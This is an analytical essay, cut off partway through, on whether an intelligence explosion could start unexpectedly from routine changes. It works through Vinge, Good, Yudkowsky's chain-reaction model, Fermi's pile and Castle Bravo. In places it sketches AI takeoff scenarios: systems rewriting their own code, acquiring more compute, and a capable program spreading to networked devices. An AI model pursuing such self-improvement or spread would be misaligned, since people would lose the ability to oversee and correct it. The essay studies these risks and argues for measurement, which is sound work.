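# Could an intelligence explosion start by surprise, from routine changes to AI systems that seem inert?

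## What Vinge claimed, and the terms needed to test it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly asking whether it could happen and how long it would take. A narrower question is how it would begin. People might see it coming for years, or it might start during ordinary engineering work, when somebody makes a small change to a system that had never done anything remarkable.

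Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, thought an intelligence explosion would likely start by accident. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he named that event the Singularity. He wrote only a few lines about its trigger, saying that the precipitating event "will likely be unexpected -- perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined the researchers exclaiming afterwards, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". He also described a different scenario, with a different mechanism, in which networked computers sit inside so many everyday objects that our artifacts might seem to wake all at once.

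### The runaway came from Good

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

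"Unquestionably" is too strong. The definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its makers could, but it doesn't specify how much better its successor would be or how long it would take to build. Good did give a reason to think the step from ordinary to superhuman ability would be short. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two.

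In Good's account, though, people build the machine deliberately. He pictured an expensive project built around a very large artificial neural network, with a human instructor teaching the machine much as one teaches a child. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a hundred million pounds without seeing the machine first. Vinge added the idea that an intelligence explosion could start by surprise.

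### Why Vinge expected a surprise

Vinge gave his reason in a parenthesis several paragraphs before the famous lines. He expected writing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". If so, he reasoned, self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. He never explicitly connected this remark to the one about startled researchers, but together they make an argument.

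In this scenario, computers get faster every year because people want them to for all sorts of purposes. Attempts to write a thinking program keep failing, even though the hardware is already fast enough to run one. Then an attempt succeeds on a machine with far more computing power than the program needs. Later writers call this surplus a hardware overhang. Suppose the program needs one unit of computing power to think at human speed, and the laboratory owns a thousand units. The laboratory can then run a thousand copies on the day the program first works, without buying more chips.

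Vinge also mentions the opposite case, which he calls far-fetched, of a program that works on hardware weaker than a brain and therefore runs slowly. The program would speed up as computers improved, so everyone would have time to get used to it, and it would be publicly known when it passed human speed.

The size of the surprise depends on the size of the overhang, which nobody in 1993 could quantify. Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain's computing power. Some thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The overhang cannot begin until hardware passes the brain, and these estimates put that moment either quite soon or very far off.

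The argument also needs extra hardware to be worth having. In comments that he wrote in 2003 for a reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, gave what he considered the strongest case against his own forecast: people might never learn to organise all that computing power into a superhuman system. He put it as a half-joking law, on which the best achievable effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. In symbols,

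S = c · log H

where S is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware, and c a constant. Under this rule a thousandfold surplus of hardware adds only three times as much as a tenfold surplus. Hardware that doubles every two years adds the same fixed amount every two years, forever. A world like that could have an enormous overhang and still no explosion, since the first working program would gain little from the spare machines.

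### How the claim changed between 1993 and 2010

The 2003 comments also added a distinction between hard and soft takeoffs to the original paper. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Vinge called it hard if it took a few hundred hours and soft if it took decades, perhaps more than a century. He and others have since drawn the boundaries in different places. A workable convention is that a hard takeoff takes hours to weeks and a soft one takes years.

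Two years later, in notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) took a more extreme position, describing a hard takeoff as lasting "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". He listed ways one might start, including the "side effect of some random, innocent experiment", a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, and the climax of an arms race. He offered the list as material for fun stories, so it is weak evidence. His comparison of the warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake is more useful, because avalanches do have precursors. A forecaster can see that a slope is heavy with snow and rate the danger as high without knowing when an avalanche will start or which skier will trigger it.

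Vinge had dropped the innocent experiment from his account by 2008, when he returned to the subject in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he expected a hard takeoff to come from "intentional research", perhaps by a group "exploring the parameter space of their general theory". A parameter space is all the combinations of values that a theory leaves open. In his scenario, the group tries combinations until an experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours.

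Vinge's 2008 scenario involves much less surprise than his 1993 one, though the takeoff is just as fast. In the 1993 scenario, researchers were adjusting a system that seemed lifeless. By 2008 they have a theory of intelligence that they believe in and are searching for the parameter values that make it work, so they have some idea what they are doing.

Vinge supported his claim about speed with comparisons to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in January 2003, and to the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Slammer is good evidence that software can copy itself onto other people's machines faster than anyone can respond, but the worm didn't become more intelligent as it spread. Humans did bring a new pace of change, but this took far longer than a few hours. Together, the examples make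 it plausible that a superhuman program could spread quickly once it existed, but they give no reason to think that one good experiment would produce such a program.

In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for another talk, Vinge (2010) moved further from the idea of a lone experiment. He now thought the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer parallel than the rise of humans. He stressed how many separate lines of research might lead to superhuman intelligence, and asked what would follow if most of them succeeded. He still wrote of an avalanche, but he now used the word for the whole broad advance rather than for a sudden onset, as he had in 2005.

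### What "tweaking some parameters" means

To judge the 1993 line one has to know what researchers adjust and what adjusts itself. A neural network is a large arithmetical formula. Numbers go in (standing for text, say, or an image), the network multiplies and adds them in many layers, and numbers come out. The multipliers inside the formula are its weights. Training begins with weights that are more or less random, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In the simplest method the rule for each weight is

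new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

where the slope measures how steeply the error rises as that weight rises. No person chooses the weights.

People do choose the learning rate, the size of the network, the mix of training data and, where training works by trial and error, which outcomes earn a reward. These are the settings, which the technical literature calls hyperparameters.

A toy example shows how a small change to one setting can determine whether a network learns. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is w²/2. The error is lowest when w is zero, and its slope is w, so each training step multiplies the weight by (1 − learning rate). If the weight starts at 10 and the learning rate is 1.9, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, and after fifty steps it is about 0.05, close to the best value. If the learning rate is 2.1, each step multiplies the weight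 by −1.1, and after fifty steps it is near 1,200 and still growing. A researcher who had tried only 2.1 would conclude that the network could not learn, even though lowering the rate slightly would fix the problem.

This effect is real, and it gives Vinge's claim modest support. Correcting the learning rate yields a network that does the job its designers built it for, which is far short of a network that surpasses them. People who train networks professionally also know about learning rates and check them early.

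Good had already distinguished weights from settings in 1965. His machine would have artificial synapses, each with a small chance of strengthening after successful use and weakening after disuse. It would also have "parameters", which the designers had to choose correctly and would find by successive approximation. Vinge did not say whether he meant weights or settings by the word. It now usually means weights, but a large model has many billions of those and nobody tweaks them by hand, so Vinge's researchers must have been changing settings.

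A typical neural network of the early 1990s had few enough weights to train on one workstation, so a researcher could change a setting and test the new value the same day. With today's largest models, the change may still be a single line in a file, but testing it at full size can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Laboratories therefore try most changes on small models first. Some changes, however, now take less effort than any that Vinge's researchers could have made, because they leave the weights alone. Engineers can rewrite a model's harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, and have a different system running the same day.

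"Catatonic" also needs updating, because models that hold conversations and write working programs are not inert. Today the claim needs a narrower meaning, for instance that a model looks incapable of doing AI research by itself and then, after a routine change, turns out to be capable of it.

### Four claims in one sentence

Much of the argument over Vinge's scenario runs together things that can be true or false separately. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, pulled two of them apart. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished the sudden emergence of highly capable AI from an explosive aftermath once it exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* credits him with the term and describes it as a discontinuity to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can), as opposed to a discontinuity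 from it. People who say "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean. Vinge's lines about the laboratory need both, and two further claims besides:

1. AI passes from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones in a single jump.
2. Once an extremely capable system exists, further progress is very rapid.
3. The change that produces the jump is of an ordinary kind, such as a new value for a setting.
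4. The people who make the change do not expect the result.

Testing the first claim requires a way to tell a jump from an ordinary good year. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures an advance by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and one new system raises it by 30, that advance equals fifteen years of progress and counts as a large discontinuity. Advances of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology generally. Because this measures departure from trend rather than speed, progress can be very fast and still continuous, provided that each system is only somewhat better than the last.

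Some of the four claims could hold while others fail. AI might take ten years to reach the level of a good human researcher, in full view, and only then begin improving itself very rapidly. The aftermath would be explosive, but the emergence would not be sudden. Or an experiment might unexpectedly produce a very capable system whose next improvement needs new chip factories, so progress would plateau after the jump. A laboratory might use its smaller models to predict exactly what the next size up will do, change only the number that sets the size, and get the result it predicted. The trigger would be ordinary, but nobody would be surprised. A radically new design might also surprise its inventors, in which case there would be surprise without an ordinary trigger.

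If an ability grows smoothly for two years before anyone tests for it, its emergence will also look sudden.

Since the 1993 scenario needs all four claims, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. As an illustration, if each had an even chance and they were independent, the scenario would have a one in sixteen chance. They are not independent, because a jump is much more likely to surprise people than a slow climb. If surprise were 90 per cent likely given a jump from an ordinary change, the scenario's probability would rise to about 11 per cent. An intelligence explosion that merely starts by surprise needs only the rapid aftermath and the failure to expect it, and poor testing could cause that failure without a jump.

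### What exactly would surprise them

"Unexpected" is also ambiguous. Researchers might be surprised that an intelligence explosion can happen at all. They might believe it can happen, but not expect a particular experiment to cause it. Or they might be sure that their experiments will eventually cause one, but be wrong about when.

Vinge expected people to know about the Singularity before it happened. In the same paper, he predicted that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work as it approached, and that its growing influence on human affairs would make the idea commonplace. Yet he wrote that it might "still be a great surprise" when it came. His startled researchers have presumably heard of the Singularity, but did not expect it at that moment or from that change. The group in his 2008 essay is even better prepared, and doesn't know only when it will happen and which combination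 will produce it.

Researchers can know the odds of a breakthrough exactly and still be surprised by when it comes. Suppose a laboratory runs a long series of experiments, each with a known 1 in 100 chance of producing the breakthrough. On average, the researchers will wait 100 experiments, but they have nearly a 10 per cent chance of success within the first 10 and a 13 per cent chance of still having nothing after 200. They cannot judge from past failures how close they are, because each attempt has the same 1 in 100 chance. Every model before the successful one is catatonic. This is about the most favourable reading of the 1993 line, and it does not require the researchers to be careless or ignorant.

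It does require that experiments either work completely or fail completely. If a setting that is nearly right gives a model that nearly works, researchers will see their results improve as they approach the right value, and so can learn from the failures. In the toy network above, a learning rate of 2.01 fails far more slowly than 2.1, and an attentive engineer would notice the difference and keep lowering the rate.

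## The argument that a small change could cross a threshold

Some processes hardly respond to many small, equal adjustments, then run away after one more of the same size. A nuclear chain reaction is the standard example. If machine intelligence behaves like that, researchers could keep making routine changes and getting ordinary results without knowing that the next change would start an intelligence explosion.

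The comparison predates both Vinge's paper and Good's. Turing (1950) used it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to answer an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He granted that an idea put into a machine might have a brief effect and then die away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. But he also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

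Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile. When given an idea, such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion of people were "supercritical", meaning that one idea may set off a whole theory, and that animals were well below the critical size. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

He didn't claim to have shown that they could. He called this passage and another analogy beside it "recitations tending to produce belief". His chain reaction also consists of ideas inside one mind, rather than machines redesigning themselves. But his analogy has the feature that matters for Vinge's scenario, because two piles made of the same materials can behave in opposite ways if one is slightly bigger.

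### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

A nuclear pile's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, brought k into the debate about AI in his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which retells the story of the first working pile.

Suppose that one improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size, each of which leads to k more. The total progress from the first improvement is

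S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the 1 is k times the whole series, so S = 1 + kS, which gives

S = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. Raising k in equal steps of 0.1 has very unequal effects:

| k | Total progress from one unit | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.0 | no limit | no limit |

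Most of the increase in the total happens between k = 0.9 and k = 1. At k = 0.99 the total is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. At exactly 1, each improvement produces another like it, and the chain never ends. Above 1, every round is larger than the one before.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* illustrates this with two values of k from the real pile that differ by about 0.12 per cent. At k = 0.9994, one starting neutron leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain reaction stops. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles roughly every 1,160 generations for as long as the pile runs.

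This arithmetic leaves out time, because k gives the growth per generation but not how long a generation lasts. In a pile, most neutrons are released at the moment of fission (prompt neutrons), but about 0.6 per cent emerge later, as the fragments decay. The first pile needed these delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction, because prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946. The delayed neutrons therefore set the pace of growth, and the reaction doubled in a minute or two. Had prompt neutrons alone given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The introduction to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, describes ordinary piles as easy to control because of the delayed neutrons, and a chain reaction that runs on prompt neutrons alone as explosive.

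A nuclear pile has two thresholds, one where the reaction sustains itself and another, at a k of about 1.006, where it becomes too fast for anyone to control. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applied the distinction to AI. When an AI system improves itself by rewriting its code or renting more computers, the improvements are like prompt neutrons. An improvement that has to wait for somebody to build a chip factory is like a delayed neutron. A laboratory might cross the first threshold and then watch the runaway unfold over years, which would be an intelligence explosion with a soft takeoff.

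### Why intelligence might have a threshold at all

Yudkowsky used the pile to set out the possibilities, and wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain in ability leads to a smaller one. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to ordinary economic growth and gradually speeds it up, a view he tentatively attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. If a prompt k is far above 1, the result is an explosion, which he expected for reasons that don't depend on physics.

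The main argument concerns what happens when a system takes over the job of improving itself. Natural selection improved brains at a fairly steady pace, and people have improved computers while their own brains stayed the same. In neither case did the thing being improved do the improving. When a system improves itself, its current ability determines how fast it progresses. A weak system will add almost nothing to the work of its human engineers, but a strong enough one will make each improvement arrive sooner than the last. Yudkowsky therefore expected any given system either to stall without outside help or to start growing rapidly. Some systems would fall in between, making slow progress by themselves, but he thought this range might be narrow and that any system in it would be drifting towards rapid growth.

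How narrow it is depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. If difficulty rises as fast as ability, a self-improving system can keep improving slowly indefinitely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had given a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that self-improvement would stall there, but it doesn't show that difficulty stays low, and he conceded that nobody understood the question well enough to calculate precisely.

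A small change could also cross a threshold by supplying the one essential piece that a design lacks. Suppose that to improve itself, a program has to read its own code, think of a change, write it, test it and keep it if it works. It succeeds at four of these five stages 90 per cent of the time and at the other only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7 per cent. If an engineer then raises the weak stage to 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises to 59 per cent, ninety times what it was before.

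This is probably the closest the threshold argument comes to Vinge's catatonic models. It's also realistic, since one faulty line can stop a whole program from working. But the engineer would have been surprised only if she had looked at nothing except the final output. Tests of the separate stages would have shown that only one of the five was failing.

### The chimpanzee and the moon landing

Our own species is the only known example of general intelligence appearing. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which is a small difference compared with the gap in what the two species have done. Yudkowsky attributed most of that gap to better organisation rather than size. He reasoned that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human one, the change would have taken far less than the roughly five million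 years it did.

He also argued that, because the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk if better organisation had only let them do the same thinking with less tissue. Their brains grew instead, so he inferred that better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He thought this kind of feedback may have driven the growth of the human brain, and that something similar could happen in AI.

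In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that the ability to model other minds might have improved our ancestors' models of their own, which made language possible, which created politics, which rewarded the quick-witted. None of these steps had to be large. He compared the process to falling up a flight of stairs, where each stair makes the next more likely. The account was speculative: he ended the list with "or something" and acknowledged that his sample size was one.

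The example does refute the sceptical argument that each equal gain in intelligence must need many times more hardware than the last, since that is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase over five million years. It also makes it plausible that modest differences in design can produce enormous differences in results.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives much weaker support to the idea of a single decisive change. Nobody knows how many changes separate us from our common ancestor, and those changes accumulated over a couple of hundred thousand generations. None of them could have been a literal missing piece, because evolution can't build four useless stages and wait for the fifth, as an engineer can. It's also unclear how much of the moon landing we should credit to brains. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and they can write things down and build on what others have learned, an objection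 Yudkowsky discussed at length. If the great gain came from passing on knowledge, a species might make that gain only once, and AI systems trained on human writing already start with a good deal of it. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be only barely past the threshold for passing on knowledge, because they communicate slowly and can't copy skills from one head to another, whereas machines could. The evidence fits both the objection and his answer.

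### What the trigger might be

Most versions of the threshold argument also include the hardware overhang, which would let the first working program run fast and in many copies. Yudkowsky argued that spare hardware might raise k as well as multiply the output. He compared this to a company buying a $1 million innovation that makes all its processes 1 per cent better. A firm worth $10 million would gain only $100,000 and lose money on the purchase, while a firm worth $1 billion would gain $10 million. Similarly, a small improvement to a program yields more when the program runs on more computers. Enough new hardware could therefore push k past 1 without any change to the design, just as adding more of the same bricks can make a pile go critical.

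Yudkowsky sketched how that might come about. A group with a great deal of money gets excited about promising early results and runs the program on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Adding computers is a routine change, so the scenario has the ordinary trigger that Vinge's 1993 lines require. Yudkowsky distinguished it from the idea of a big computer spontaneously waking up, which he considered about as sensible as the old belief that dirty shirts and straw breed mice. His scenario also lacks Vinge's catatonic models, because the program can already improve itself to a significant degree, and people spend the money because they have noticed this.

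The starting point might still be unimpressive by human standards. Good's explosion began with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, which Yudkowsky considered sufficient but far more than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any knowledge of computer science, by trying an enormous number of organisms (he cites an estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰). A program that was worse at AI research than a human expert, but made many more attempts and used each success in the next search, might start an explosion well before it reached the level of a human genius. His median guess put the threshold somewhere between a good program for speeding up other programs and a fast, many-handed copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he acknowledged is a very wide range.

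Researchers push past some previous combination of cleverness and brute force all the time, and when he wrote, none of these advances had set off an explosion. He suggested estimating the risk with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures, and starting from complete ignorance of the odds, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). So if 98 such advances have passed without incident, the next has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an explosion, but the chance that at least one of the next 99 will do so is 50 per cent.

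The rule relies on the strong assumption that all the experiments are alike. It doesn't account for what researchers might learn from the results along the way, and the builders of the first pile learned a great deal from theirs.

### How Fermi's team knew when the pile would start

The pile stood in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. Enrico Fermi's team built it from layers of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. Every brick they added gave neutrons more chances to hit uranium before escaping, which raised k. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* draws the lesson that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been disastrously wrong.

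Fermi (1952) explained in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the team took measurements throughout construction to make sure they could not reach the critical size inadvertently. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplies them. Every night the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity.

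The count from the foil rises roughly as 1/(1 − k), so it shoots upward near the threshold, and a curve that is shooting upward is hard to extend by eye. Its reciprocal is much easier to read, because it falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius, in centimetres, by the foil count, which corrects for the pile's growing size. Some of his readings were:

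| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius² ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Forecasting the critical point requires only drawing a straight line through two readings and extending it to zero. A line through the readings at layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49. A line through layers 45 and 51 reaches it just past layer 54, and one through layers 51 and 54 just before layer 56, which is about where Fermi placed the critical point. The early forecasts were off by several layers, but they erred on the safe side by placing the critical point too early, and they improved as the pile grew.

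Theory alone would have predicted the critical point less accurately. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the U.S. government's official history of the bomb project, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, because earlier experiments had slightly underestimated the quality of the materials. Fermi put the error in k at 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the roughly 0.0006 that the last layer added. At that rate, ten more layers would have carried the pile to the second threshold, where it no longer needs delayed neutrons, and the cautious plan allowed for nearly twenty. So Yudkowsky's warning is right about a team that followed its plan and measured nothing, but a team that went only one layer too far would have seen its counter readings double every minute or so and had time to respond.

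The physicists also took precautions against crossing the threshold by surprise. Allardice and Trapnell (1946), in *The First Pile*, an account based on the recollections of people who were there, report that the team first built thirty smaller experimental piles, and that Fermi predicted the critical point days in advance, almost to the exact brick. Well before adding the last layers, the builders inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, so the finished pile could not start by itself. On 2 December 1942 they drew out the final control rod in stages. At each stage the neutron count rose and levelled off, and Fermi announced beforehand where it would stop. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. At 3.25 in the afternoon Fermi said that the next pull would make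 the reaction self-sustaining. It did, and he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The threshold in Fermi's experiment was as sharp as Yudkowsky describes, but it surprised nobody in the room. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Fermi had a model that predicted the jump, so the story was a reason to trust people with good models over people who warn that anything might happen. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had no such model of AI, so the story showed only that a sudden change was plausible.

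Yudkowsky more or less agreed that the model was missing, but drew the opposite lesson. Fermi could pull the rod out in careful steps because he understood neutrons. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so nobody should expect to announce the critical moment in advance. Discoveries also differ from one another in ways that neutrons don't, which makes it hard to count how many discoveries each one causes, and AI researchers have no tool for this as simple as the indium foil.

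Even so, the pile was far from catatonic before it went critical. The foil count rose almost three hundredfold between layers 15 and 54, and an observer who knew no nuclear physics could have seen that something was building up. The same arithmetic that makes the threshold sharp also produces a warning if k rises in small steps. If a laboratory raised k from 0.5 by 0.01 at a time, the total progress from each improvement would climb from 2 to 100 before the next step removed the limit. If it raised k by 0.3 at a time, it would see 2, then 5, then a runaway. The surprise Vinge imagined requires either a step that is large compared with the remaining distance to the threshold, or researchers who aren't measuring how much further progress each improvement brings.

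Near the threshold, good measurements can show that a runaway is close and still leave some doubt about whether it has begun. Fermi noted that when k is just below 1, the count takes a long time to settle. After ten generations, a chain at k = 0.99 has shrunk by about a tenth and one at k = 1.01 has grown by about a tenth, changes that could be mistaken for noise. The difference is plain only after a hundred generations, when the first chain is at 37 per cent of its starting size and the second is at 270 per cent.

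### When the theory was good and the forecast was wrong

On 1 March 1954, American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, between two and three times the forecast.

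The designers' mistake was about the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen that they were using for the first time. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which they counted on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses. The rest was lithium-7. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium as well, so the bomb had much more fuel than its designers thought. Sonicbomb, a hobbyist website and so a weaker source, adds that they had expected the lithium-7 to be inert, and that the head of theoretical design at Los Alamos had speculated that the yield might exceed the prediction by as much as 20 per cent. The yield exceeded the predicted 6 megatons by 150 per cent.

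Castle Bravo was the largest American nuclear explosion and the only American test that promptly harmed civilians, according to a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

In one respect, Bravo supports Vinge's argument better than the pile does. The experts involved had a mature theory, earlier tests to learn from, and strong reasons to get the answer right. They still assumed that most of the lithium was inert, but it reacted once conditions became extreme enough. Similarly, an AI component that made no difference in small experiments could matter a great deal in a large one. Measurement helps only if someone has correctly identified which quantities to measure.

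Bravo differs from Vinge's 1993 scenario in other respects. Bravo's designers meant to cause an enormous explosion and underestimated its size by a factor of less than three, whereas Vinge's researchers are wrong about whether anything will happen at all. The error in Bravo also involved an extra source of fuel rather than a threshold.

The two cases also differ in how much the experimenters could learn by going slowly. Fermi could pull a rod out six inches, wait, and push it back. Bravo's designers had to let the whole reaction run to find out what it would do. Training a large AI model lies somewhere between the two, since engineers can stop a run partway and test the model. Whether they would learn enough depends on whether a model's abilities build up gradually during training or appear late and all at once.

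## The argument that a network of machines could wake as a whole

In Vinge's other scenario, people connect an enormous number of ordinary machines for ordinary reasons, until the whole network can do something that none of its parts can. The scenario involves no laboratory, and no training run that engineers could halt.

### The Internet and Digital Gaia

Vinge described two networks that might wake as a whole. In the Internet Scenario of his 2008 essay, as Gizmodo summarises it, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of embedded microprocessors becomes that effective by itself. These microprocessors are small computers inside things that people don't think of as computers, such as boilers or car brakes.

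In the Internet scenario, people supply much of the intelligence, so the network is never inert, even on its first day. Vinge noted in 2010 that the human part is limited to a few billion people, while the machine part can grow far more, and he hoped that something like humanity could guide what followed. Digital Gaia is the version in which inert machines might wake.

In notes for a talk to librarians in 2011, Vinge listed the mesh's ingredients: networked processors, sensors, effectors (parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves), data storage, and localizers, which work out where a device is. Most objects would hold a record of what and where they are, and could pass messages through their neighbours to anywhere in the connected world. In 2010 he had called this "a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". In the two sets of notes, he describes the hardware and recommends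 some novels, but doesn't explain how the mesh would become superhuman.

Vinge didn't always expect the change to be quick, either. In notes for a 2005 talk at a USENIX computing conference, he summed up the embedded scenario as "The physical world awakes" and used it to illustrate a soft takeoff, which might leave time to plan (Vinge, 2005).

Vinge's 1993 sentence is also more cautious than people might remember. According to the quotation site organism.earth, he wrote only that "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". The word "seem" allows a reading in which the network contributes no intelligence at all. If a laboratory produced one very capable program, which then spread to every networked lock, car and thermostat, their owners would see everything wake together, although only one program was new. That would be another case of the laboratory surprise. The network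 is a separate route to an intelligence explosion only if the connections themselves contribute some of the intelligence.

"Wake" also conflates having experiences, which is part of being awake in the ordinary sense, with being capable. In 1993 Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, as though one came with the other. Capability can be observed in what a system does, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. An intelligence explosion needs only capability, and a mesh of sensors might be superb at engineering without experiencing anything, or the reverse.

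### How connection can change abruptly

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, predicted that large AI systems would undergo phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water. As the links between its parts multiplied, a system would suddenly change from disjointed pieces into a coherent structure. In a student essay on this work, *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, Luu (2017) found the result unsurprising because mathematicians and physicists already knew that similar models, including random graphs, have phase transitions.

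A random graph is a set of points, or nodes, with links between pairs chosen at random. Imagine a million devices joined this way. Two devices are in the same cluster if a message can get from one to the other along the links. Let c be the average number of links per device and S the share of devices in the largest cluster.

A device is outside the largest cluster only if none of its links leads into it. Take any one of the other n devices. It has a c/n chance of being linked to ours and a chance S of being in the largest cluster, so it provides a way in with probability cS/n. The chance that all n devices fail to provide one is (1 − cS/n)ⁿ, which for large n is e^(−cS). Therefore

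S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation, and up to c = 1 it is the only solution. Above 1 a second solution appears, and it gives the size of the largest cluster:

| Average links per device (c) | Share in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

In a network of a million devices, raising c, the average number of links per device, from 0.9 to 1.1 means adding 100,000 links to the existing 450,000. The largest cluster then grows from well under 1 per cent of the devices to about 17.6 per cent, although the devices themselves are unchanged and the new links are of the same kind as the old ones.

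This works like the chain reaction, with c in place of k, so anyone mapping the clusters would see them growing before the threshold. Just past the threshold, at c = 1.01, the largest cluster still holds only 2 per cent of the devices, so it doesn't jump straight to its final size.

This is hard to apply to Digital Gaia because real networks crossed the threshold long ago. Engineers build the Internet so that any device on it can, in principle, reach any other, so adding another billion devices only makes the single cluster bigger. If connection alone were enough to wake a network, the Internet would already have woken. Vinge's mesh would also be past the threshold from the start, because he stipulated that messages could travel anywhere in it.

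### What the 1987 experiment measured

Two devices can be connected without having much effect on each other, so the argument would be stronger if it were based on a threshold in influence. The Xerox group found such a threshold when it tested the theory on a kind of program that psychologists used as a model of memory (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987, *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*). Each node in the program stands for a concept, and activity at one node spreads to the nodes linked to it, so activating "dog" also partly activates "bone". The program then picks out the most active concepts as the relevant ones.

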